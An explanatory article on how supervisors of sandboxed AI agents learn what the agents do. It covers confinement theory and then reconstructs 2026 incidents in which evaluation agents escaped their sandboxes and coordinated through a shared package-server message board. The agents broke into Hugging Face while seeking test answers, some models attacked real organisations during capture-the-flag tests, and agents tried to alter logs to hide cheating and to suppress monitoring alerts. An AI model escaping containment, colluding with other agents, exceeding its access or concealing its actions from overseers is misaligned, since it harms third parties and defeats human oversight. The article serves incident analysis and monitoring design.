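# Monitoring a sandboxed AI system: gaps in the record, revealing metadata and filters that hide warnings

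## What does it mean to supervise an isolated AI system through a channel?

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. AI developers and independent evaluators use sandboxes to test AI models, especially agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. The people responsible for a test rarely watch it happen. They learn about the system through transcripts, logs, alerts and reports, which together make up the supervising channel, so how well they can judge the system depends on the quality of that channel.

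The theory behind this kind of supervision dates from 1973, when a computer scientist asked how an operating system could stop a program from leaking what it had read. Supervision became more important in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### An ordinary test run

As a typical example, suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a new model finds security flaws. She puts a practice server with a planted flaw inside a sandbox. A control program, usually called the harness, sends the model its task. The model writes its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then requests a tool call, such as listing files or running a script. The sandbox executes the command, the harness returns the result, and the model reasons again. After a few hundred rounds, the model reports success or gives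 up.

Agents need a fair amount of freedom to do such work. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents on Linux machines, lists their usual activities as editing files, installing packages, running tests and calling services over the network. The sandbox limits each of these. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends limits that include a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them explicitly. Many legitimate tasks require an agent to reach a package library or another model, so a working sandbox usually has a few deliberate openings.

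The harness stores a transcript of the run, which contains the messages, the tool calls, the tool results and, where the developer keeps it, the reasoning. Other software collects metadata, which is data about activity rather than its content, such as times, sizes, destinations, accounts and volumes. Metadata can show a great deal of activity that the transcript omits. Suppose the agent runs a script that works for forty minutes, opens a hundred network connections and then prints the word "done". The transcript contains only the command and the word "done", so the running time and the connections appear only in the metadata, if anyone collected it.

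Isolation matters more in these tests than in ordinary software testing because evaluators often switch some safeguards off. They want to know what would happen if a user got past a model's refusals, and they learn little about whether a model could attack a server if it refuses every request to do so. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes switching safeguards off as deliberately relaxing selected controls to observe behaviour that they would otherwise suppress. Lu also advises caution because an agent that fails a test, unlike conventional software, may make a new plan, look for another tool or search somewhere else, and access to the real internet can help it get a good score.

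Lu's remedy is nested containment, in which evaluators relax safeguards inside the sandbox and keep a second boundary around it at full strength. That boundary can be simple. For example, a network rule can block the public internet without analyzing the agent's plans. Lu reports no trial of this architecture, but the reasoning behind the outer boundary is sound as far as it goes, because checking one narrow condition is often much easier than predicting what a capable agent will do.

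### From activity to decision

Several steps separate an event in the sandbox from someone acting on it. The agent does something, and software records part of it. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, examines the record and flags some of it. A filter then passes on only part of the information. For example, an alert threshold drops low scores, a search returns matching lines, a summary shortens two hundred steps to a paragraph, or a redaction removes a name. Finally, someone escalates the flagged event to a person with the authority to stop the run, who decides what to do.

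Activity can go missing at the start of this path because nobody recorded it. Lu points out that a program started by an agent may keep running after the agent is stopped. If the harness closes the transcript when the agent stops, the transcript won't show what the program does next. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, describes the general problem as a mismatch between the effects a system can produce and the effects its overseers cover. The two seldom match because teams define them separately. In his example, an agent's outgoing email passes through a content filter, but its browsing tool, which can also send data out, has no filter. McCann works for a company with an interest in the architecture he recommends, but the mismatch does not depend on that architecture.

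Supervisors can also miss activity that was recorded. For example, if the monitor gives step 143 a suspicion score of 0.6 and the alert threshold is 0.7, no alert goes out. The record still exists, so an investigator who knows where to look can find it weeks later, which is impossible for an event that left no record.

Information can also flow where nobody intended. Lu gives the example of agents that should work separately but leave messages for one another on a shared service. An agent may also notice from the behaviour of its environment that someone is watching. Supervisors, too, may learn something by accident, as when run times and data volumes reveal an ability that nobody set out to measure. More logging leaves less information unrecorded and better monitors reduce what the filters lose, but neither closes an unintended path, and extra logging can create one.

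For events that should reach a decision-maker, the steps combine into a simple product:

P(a serious event reaches a decision-maker) = coverage × recall × P(escalation)

Coverage is the share of the system's activity that someone records and examines. Recall is the share of serious events that the monitor flags, counting only events in the examined records. Escalation, the last factor, is the chance that a serious event, once flagged, reaches someone who can act on it.

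With invented values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.405. Out of a hundred serious events, ninety fall within the examined records, the monitor flags eighty-one of those, and about forty reach someone with authority. A channel with two good components can therefore still fail to report most serious events to anyone who can act on them. Perfect recall in the monitor would raise the result only to 0.45, while raising the chance of escalation from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.73.

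Coverage measures the share of activity that is recorded, so it equals the chance of recording a serious event only if serious events are recorded as often as other activity. If an agent tends to use unwatched routes, or a log cuts out whenever the system is overloaded, coverage could be 0.9 for activity as a whole but much lower for serious events. The chance of catching at least one of several events also depends on whether they are missed independently. If a run contains three serious events and the channel catches each independently with probability 0.405, the chance of catching at least one is about 0.79. If any gap that hides one event hides all three, that chance stays near 0.41.

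The factors also affect one another. Lowering the alert threshold raises recall, but it usually also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless records that the monitor flags. Reviewers with more false alarms to clear may escalate fewer real ones. Lu suggests that selected high-risk runs can justify a lower threshold and closer review, even though this means more work for the evaluators.

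### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists encountered the problem of unintended information flows long before they had AI agents to test. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a program, the service, that belongs to someone else. The service has to read the customer's confidential data to do its job, and the customer needs to be sure that it does not pass the data to the service's owner.

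Lampson saw that a service can harm its customer in two ways, which leave different evidence. If the service does its work badly, the customer can point to the incorrect outputs as proof. A leak will generally leave "no indication that the security of the data has been compromised," and the customer gets the same correct results she would get from an honest program.

He sorted the possible leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places kept by the operating system that the service can write to and an outsider can read, now or later, such as a temporary file. Some are less obvious. On a machine that locks files in use, for example, an outsider may learn something from whether the service has a certain file open. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce anyway. Covert channels are paths that nobody designed for communication, such as the service's effect on how fast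 the machine runs. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption to the covert class and describe timing channels, which carry information in the timing of events rather than in the events themselves.

In Lampson's best-known example, the service's owner must get a copy of the customer's bill, and the service can encode the customer's data in it. Suppose the customer would accept any amount from $100.00 to $109.99. The service can then choose among 1,000 amounts, which lets it encode log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is enough for an American credit score between 300 and 850. The customer sees a plausible price, and the owner, who knows the code, can work out the score from it.

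How much of this could anyone close off? Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation: a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He thought it sufficient and "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak. His workable alternative asks the customer to trust the core of the operating system, which he calls the supervisor (a piece of software, in his usage, and not a person), and to confine every other untrusted program that the service calls. On top of that come two principles:

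- *Masking*: the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer computes the amount from published prices, and the owner may accept or refuse it, as with a purchase order.
- *Enforcement*: the supervisor makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity.

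Enforcement may take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested that customers who can tolerate some leakage limit the capacity of the covert channels instead of closing them. He estimated that restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

He argued that a trustworthy supervisor is possible and that the number of channels, though "surprisingly large", is finite. But someone has to list them all, and he thought there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He acknowledged that he had blocked only the leaks that he and a colleague had thought of.

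An evaluation transcript is roughly like Lampson's bill. It is a legitimate channel, the confined system writes much of its content, and a reader can check whether it looks plausible far more easily than whether it is complete. The evaluator's position is harder than that of Lampson's customer, who could compute the bill herself. An evaluator cannot write the agent's transcript for it, because she runs the test to find out what the agent will do.

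Limiting a channel's capacity also protects less when the confined program can choose what to send. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a limit on leaked bits need not limit harm. Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic agent has a reason to leak the most damaging fragment of a record. If sender and receiver both regard the same fact as the obvious one to pass on (such as whether a person will default on a loan), one bit may be enough to cause serious harm. He gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the link between bits and harm: the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared understanding needed to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel's capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available.

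The argument is theoretical and depends on there being a receiver who can interpret the signal, so it applies poorly to a lone agent with no receiver. It applies better to many agents running at once. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models converge on the same conventions in coordination games, and copies of a single model seem especially likely to do so.

### Yampolskiy and the confinement of AI

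In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011; printed in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012), Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to artificial intelligence. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2010 that developers keep AI systems in simulated worlds until they understood how the systems tend to behave. Chalmers doubted that the isolation could be perfect. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates his difficulty that if a machine in a virtual world must not reveal anything about the real one, it cannot help with any real-world problem. Lampson's objection to total isolation was the same. A perfectly sealed system would be safe but useless, and an evaluator could learn nothing from it.

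Lampson worried about confining a service whose programmer had built in a trick, while Yampolskiy writes about confining a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the people guarding it. Such a system might discover channels that its designers never considered. *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy's essay for general readers, gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send signals in Morse code.

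His answer was to limit the system's output. People would ask it only "safe questions", meaning questions that humans could eventually answer without it. Suppose researchers have two candidate cures for a cancer, each needing three years of work, and no reason to prefer either, so they ask the system which to try first. The reply takes a single bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. If the system misleads them, the cure comes three years late, but they already risked that delay by choosing at random. The rule therefore limits the harm an answer can do as well as the information it carries, which partly answers the objection that Schroeder de Witt raised later. But it is unclear how many useful questions would qualify, and a long series of one-bit answers can together carry a longer message.

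The rule would also be of little help in a modern evaluation, because the evaluator of a sandboxed agent wants thousands of lines of output as evidence. Reading that output also gives the system a way to influence her. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, warns that some natural goals would give a human-level system reasons to tamper with its test environment or to talk its operators into something dangerous. Slides on the same subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) include accurate log files and reliable tripwires among the things a container must guarantee. By that standard, a sandbox with an untrustworthy log has failed even if nothing has got out.

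Yampolskiy made weaker claims for confinement than Lampson had. He wrote that his protocol "might delay" the harm from a superintelligence, and he thought secure long-term confinement unlikely. By 2020, in *On Controllability of AI*, he was calling powerful AI systems uncontainable. Part of the support for this view comes from *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, where Alfonseca et al. argue that total containment is impossible in principle because no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

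That result covers arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy himself noted, so it does not settle whether a particular sandbox will hold a particular agent. It also concerns predicting what a program will do, whereas Lampson's rules require only controlling what the program can affect. The more serious obstacle for a working evaluator is that she cannot show that her list of channels is complete, a problem Lampson conceded in 1973.

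Current practice largely accepts that sandboxes leave some paths open. *Sandlock*, for example, does not try to counter side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing, or flaws in the core of the operating system. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it means that a sandbox can work exactly as specified while those paths stay open.

### What silence is worth

Suppose, then, that a run ends and nobody has raised an alarm. What may a supervisor conclude from a quiet channel?

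The chain formula gives a way to start. Say she believed beforehand that the run had a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious event, and that her channel would bring such an event to her with probability 0.405. Leaving false alarms aside, silence follows for certain if nothing happened, and with probability 0.595 if something did. Her revised estimate is

(0.10 × 0.595) / (0.10 × 0.595 + 0.90) ≈ 0.062

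The silence has lowered her estimate from 10 per cent to about 6. If the channel caught such events 95 per cent of the time, the same silence would have lowered it to roughly half of one per cent. Which estimate is justified depends on the quality of the channel. She can estimate recall by planting known events in the records and counting how many the monitor flags, and she can rehearse escalation. Coverage is harder to estimate because she cannot use the record to count activity that left no record.

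## What did supervisors see and miss when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

OpenAI staff noticed signs of misbehaviour in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but the company's agents still began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind the intrusion only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had told the public about it.

Most of the public chronology comes from OpenAI, which released a 37-page technical report on August 26 along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published an independent analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account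 of the May and June warnings therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

The agents worked in sandboxes, most of which had no direct internet connection. They could install software from a package server, a commercial product called Artifactory that OpenAI ran internally. Working sandboxes tend to have deliberate openings like this one. The server needed some internet access of its own to fetch packages, and many workloads shared a single login for it.

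The case centred on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off and did not use its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations.

### First signs, April to June

The first known instance, according to OpenAI, was on April 20, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the package server. OpenAI mentions no alert and nobody who saw the file at the time, so investigators probably found it when they reconstructed the history months later. It is hard to fault anyone for missing it, since one stray file on a busy server means little until somebody knows what happened afterwards.

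In May, agents began using files to leave each other messages. On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found such notes, and they began to leave their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents didn't have to break into anything to build it, because the shared login already let them write to the server. A security tool that looks for break-ins would have found little, since the server's log would have shown a valid account using a service it had permission to use.

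On May 26, agents found a way to reach the internet through the package server, partly by using information from the message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated research workload created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access.

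OpenAI does not name the team or explain which record the team was reading or whom the team told. OpenAI says that nearly six weeks later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed.

This was probably the easiest time to intervene, because the model that later led the attack was still in training, with the message board and the internet route both open. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. When OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, while the serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Inaction therefore probably did more harm than just leaving a security hole open for a few weeks, because the agents were also learning to use such holes.

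On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used a flaw in the package server to gain administrator rights and created two accounts for themselves. On June 27 a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to learn which services answer. This time the alert reached people whose job was to respond, and they traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

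Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert among the missed warnings. The staff had some reason for their decision, though. ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking targets, so a security team would more or less expect a port sweep from one of its runs, and an alert with a known internal cause looks a lot like a false alarm.

But besides the sweep, the responders had found a message board and a path into the rest of the research network. Nobody had given the agents either one, and the sandbox should have allowed neither. Pausing a test also disrupts less than taking down a service that customers depend on. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the responders knew about the day-old administrator accounts. If they didn't, they were judging the sweep without the most alarming fact.

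### The outage and the restart

The agents kept their administrator access for more than a week. They installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server, and they traded results and credentials on the board. Supervisors noticed because the volume of activity made the server unavailable late on July 4, and a monitoring system raised an alert on July 5. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and the plug-ins, which together showed that somebody had taken control of the server.

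An outage is a poor alarm for this purpose because it depends on how active the agents are and hardly at all on what they are doing. If the agents had been less active, the server might have stayed up and they might have kept their access.

OpenAI responded quickly by the usual standards of computer security. Staff took the server offline on July 5, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running shortly after 01:00 on July 6 (all times are UTC). They also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the route by which the agents had become administrators, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect.

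Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again at six minutes past midnight, and by the afternoon of July 8 they had a new message board.

OpenAI's timeline includes one more possible signal between the two. On July 6, soon after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed. OpenAI does not specify whether agents or its own staff made them. The failures showed that the block worked in either case, but if agents made the attempts, they were still looking for a way out.

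The responders treated the episode as a server compromise and rebuilt the server, which could not change the agents' habits. OpenAI notes that the agents that built the second board came from the model that had trained while the first board was up.

### The intrusion

On July 9 agents ran code in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. In the early hours of July 11 an agent obtained internal secrets from a Hugging Face production server, and that afternoon agents began running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Less than 13 hours after first running code there, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded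 four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, took part.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already used public code to derive the secret string that counts as a solution, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

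OpenAI lists no alerts between the July 7 restart and July 19. Some data from this period is missing, and METR later estimated how much, but the agents still left many traces, including messages, credentials and reasoning that described the attack in plain words.

Hugging Face noticed the attack. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf described the discovery at a conference in Helsinki in November. The security team first saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. Because so many ran in parallel, and in such an unusual way, the team soon concluded that it was not dealing with an ordinary human attacker.

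The first commercial models that the investigating team tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, on its own machines to go through a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

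On July 19, at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts tied to the package server. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took over a machine underneath the package server. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials.

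On July 20, the two companies found that their investigations overlapped and that each had part of the evidence. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

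By July 23, staff reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down, but they had missed another version of the model that had little traffic. They later found it and shut it down on July 29.

### Missing data and unused data

Some of this failure came from missing data. The evaluations had no chain-of-thought monitor, so nobody was reading the agents' reasoning as they produced it. In the product formula for supervising channels, this means coverage was low, but the gap could be filled later because OpenAI had stored the reasoning and could go through it in August. The shared login probably contributed too, because when many agents use one account, the account name in a log entry doesn't identify which agent acted.

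Other gaps are permanent or at least unknown. OpenAI describes many of its dates as the "first confirmed" or "first known" instance of an event, so earlier instances may have left no trace. It also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. This is only partly reassuring, because an attempt that fully succeeded would be the hardest to observe.

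Still, OpenAI could later date dozens of events to the minute, so most of the evidence was there. People also made the early sightings at the time, and the larger failure came afterward.

The technical report describes two different problems with the response of July 5 and 6, after the outage. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not then know that the message board existed, and they did not see "the significance of the inter-agent communication activity".

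The leaders did not know the board existed because others at OpenAI failed to pass the information on. An internal team had seen the board in late May, and the June 27 responders had identified it a week before the outage. Those responders were on-call staff, so they presumably worked under the same leaders. OpenAI does not explain why the finding did not reach the leaders.

Even after a briefing, a responder might not have understood why the board mattered. Agents leaving each other notes about missing files could easily pass for a curiosity. The notes were dangerous because they connected runs that everyone had assessed separately. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a single agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping its sandbox during a run. Among a thousand isolated agents, about one gets out. If that agent can post instructions for the rest, hundreds could get out. A responder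 who examined any one run would have seen a fairly ordinary agent with a few strange files.

OpenAI gives another reason in its plan for improvement, which is that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That seems right, and it may explain much of why teams didn't alert each other. Security engineers have no obvious reason to raise an urgent alarm about a sweep from a hacking test, because they expect that kind of noise. The same is true of researchers who see an agent try to use an unintended tool, since they know this as a common training problem and add it to a list of things to fix.

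OpenAI's two accounts of August 26 differ slightly on how much to blame the response. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have". IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes the more critical view in its title, and the dates support that view.

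California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the charge that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape while assuring the public of constant oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

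On the published facts, staff received the June 27 alert, investigated it, got the cause largely right and decided to let the run continue, so neither "ignored" nor "missed" fits very well. The formula for a supervising channel doesn't include that decision, because it only covers the steps until a serious event reaches someone who can act. A fourth factor would be the chance that this person then acts, which is the factor that failed on June 27.

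### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has since changed what it monitors and how its staff must respond to alerts. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in the class of Astra, the flagship that followed, the requirement covers all tool use.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

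The run continued on June 27 because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the pause rule, somebody now has to justify continuing.

The new rule's effect depends on what counts as a false positive. The June responders correctly traced the port sweep to one of OpenAI's own tests, which made it sound innocent. If an explanation like that is enough to clear an alert, the rule would have changed nothing. OpenAI seems to intend a stricter reading, since its draft triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which were present on June 27.

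The events of July 19 give a rough idea of how much a faster response might help. If both half-hour limits had applied to that day's alert and staff had met them, they would have paused the runs by 13:03, before the agents reached the stored secrets at 14:43 and took over the machine beneath the server at 15:59. This comparison assumes that the alert would have qualified as severe and that pausing the runs would have stopped everything the agents had started. The second assumption is shaky because, as Lu warns, a program can keep running after the agent that started it has stopped.

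The rules also take effect only after an alert arrives. In his complaint, Bonta cites a disclosure that OpenAI made in early October. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company had discovered that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The August assurance about unaltered logs covered only the attempts that OpenAI had observed in its Hugging Face investigation, so it should not give anyone much confidence about later agents.

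### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring system had been running at the time, it would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The claim seems plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized", which any competent monitor would flag.

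It is less clear what OpenAI is claiming. It does not identify the initial relevant activity or the moment at which the breach began. The timeline offers several candidates for each:

| Event | Hours before a Hugging Face server gave up secrets (July 11, 04:38) | Hours before agents first ran commands there (July 11, 16:07) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet (July 8, 00:06) | 77 | 88 |
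| Agents start the new message board (July 8, 16:01) | 61 | 72 |
| Agents run code in an application hosted on Modal (July 9, 08:30) | 44 | 56 |
| Agents share 14 Hugging Face credentials (July 10, 09:41) | 19 | 30 |

If the monitor would have reacted to the first internet access, OpenAI's "more than a day" is an understatement, since the alert would have come more than three days ahead. If it would have reacted only to the stolen credentials, the claim is true when measured to the first command on Hugging Face, but not to the first leaked secret. The claim also leaves out the application on Modal. An alert sent 30 hours before the first Hugging Face command would have come about a day too late for that application's owner.

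A worse problem with the evidence is that when OpenAI reviewed its old records, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the types of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor will do well on the case it was tuned to catch. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that tuning went into the system it now runs, and it gives no false-positive rate for either version. That rate matters because a monitor that pages the security team fifty times a day would also have paged it before the breach, but the team might well have stopped reading the alerts by then.

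The claim is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight, about a system it had reason to present favourably. It may be correct. But the older security tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and the run continued. An extra day of notice helps only if the pause rule works, and that rule would have helped a great deal in June without any new monitor.

### Anthropic's three breaches

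The disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It began the review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found six runs in which a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The earliest breach dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for around three months.

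Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and machines that both believed to be sealed had a working internet connection. The models could therefore get online without breaking out of a sandbox, although the prompt told them they had no internet access. They were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they generally treated the real systems they found as part of the game.

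The transcripts contained clear signs that something was wrong. In all four runs that hit one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry after noting that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

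A monitor that searched for a model's remarks about real targets might have flagged some of these runs in April. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped find the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Occasional spot checks would not have been enough. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of them, about 1,400 transcripts, would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing even one of the six. The reviewer might also have misread it, because a person who believes that the test range is sealed will tend to mistake a real company's website for a realistic prop, as the models did.

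The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the activity either. The registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems, but Anthropic does not suggest that the removal alerted anyone to the package's origin. Hugging Face, by contrast, caught the attack it faced, probably in large part because it was so conspicuous, with hundreds of agents active at once over two and a half days.

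Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's briefing, compares OpenAI and Anthropic on who knew and when. It credits Anthropic with a proactive review and, based on press reports, puts OpenAI's delay at roughly a week. But by the dates OpenAI later published, the match with Hugging Face came 12 days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8 and 55 days after the first escape through the package server in May. Anthropic's review was proactive in the sense that no victim had complained, but it began two days after a competitor's public admission. Anthropic's oldest breach had also gone unnoticed for longer than any of OpenAI's signals from May onwards.

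Monitoring also failed at different stages at the two companies. At Anthropic, nobody had read the relevant transcripts with the right question in mind, and once somebody did, they found the answer in a day. People at OpenAI had looked and seen part of the answer, but testing continued.

### Other cases

Incidents in testing were not confined to these two companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Irregular also had cases involving Meta and Google. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has described incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. AISI's figure is about 8 per cent of runs, far above Anthropic's one in 23,500. But an unsanctioned action is a much broader category than a break-in at a real organisation,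 so the two rates cannot be used to rank the models or the laboratories.

OpenAI was clearly quicker to act on a warning sign in its next widely reported incident. According to a Press Trust of India report from September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on September 20 and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and its account was public by September 25. In the spring, disallowed internet access had continued for weeks after a team saw it.

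SMARTmania reports that the company then went well beyond halting the affected run and paused the training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards are ready. By then it was also dealing with its models' unauthorised access in June to Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare statistics.

There were more such events than the named ones. According to California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an account of the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. Both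 figures can include only the losses of control that OpenAI eventually noticed.

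## How can anyone tell how complete a monitoring record is?

Because a monitoring record does not show its own gaps, an investigator needs a second trace of the same activity, produced in some other way, to estimate what is missing. The investigator can then check how much of the second trace also appears in the record.

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators had such a trace by luck. The agents' message board was on the package server, separate from the system that stores transcripts, so a message could survive there even if its author's transcript was missing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, used the board to check the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

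### Tracing messages to their authors

OpenAI copied the board's storage area on July 20. The copy held about 20 million entries, and 1.2 million began with the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of larger files. After piecing the fragments together, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, including about 63,000 ordinary messages.

The investigators drew 100 ordinary messages at random, and for each one, an AI analyst searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote it. If the transcripts were complete, every message's author would appear in them, so the share of messages whose author was found estimates how much of the agents' activity the transcripts cover.

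In early August they tried this on about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search traced three of them to their authors. OpenAI later looked more closely and traced six. It also repeated the exercise on a larger scale, drawing 2,000 messages and keeping about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25 per cent of those. Because the search misses some authors who are in the set, the real share was probably a little higher, and OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of agent activity.

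So the transcripts the investigators had been studying covered perhaps a third of the attack. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of intrusion, and the investigators warned in a draft that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300.

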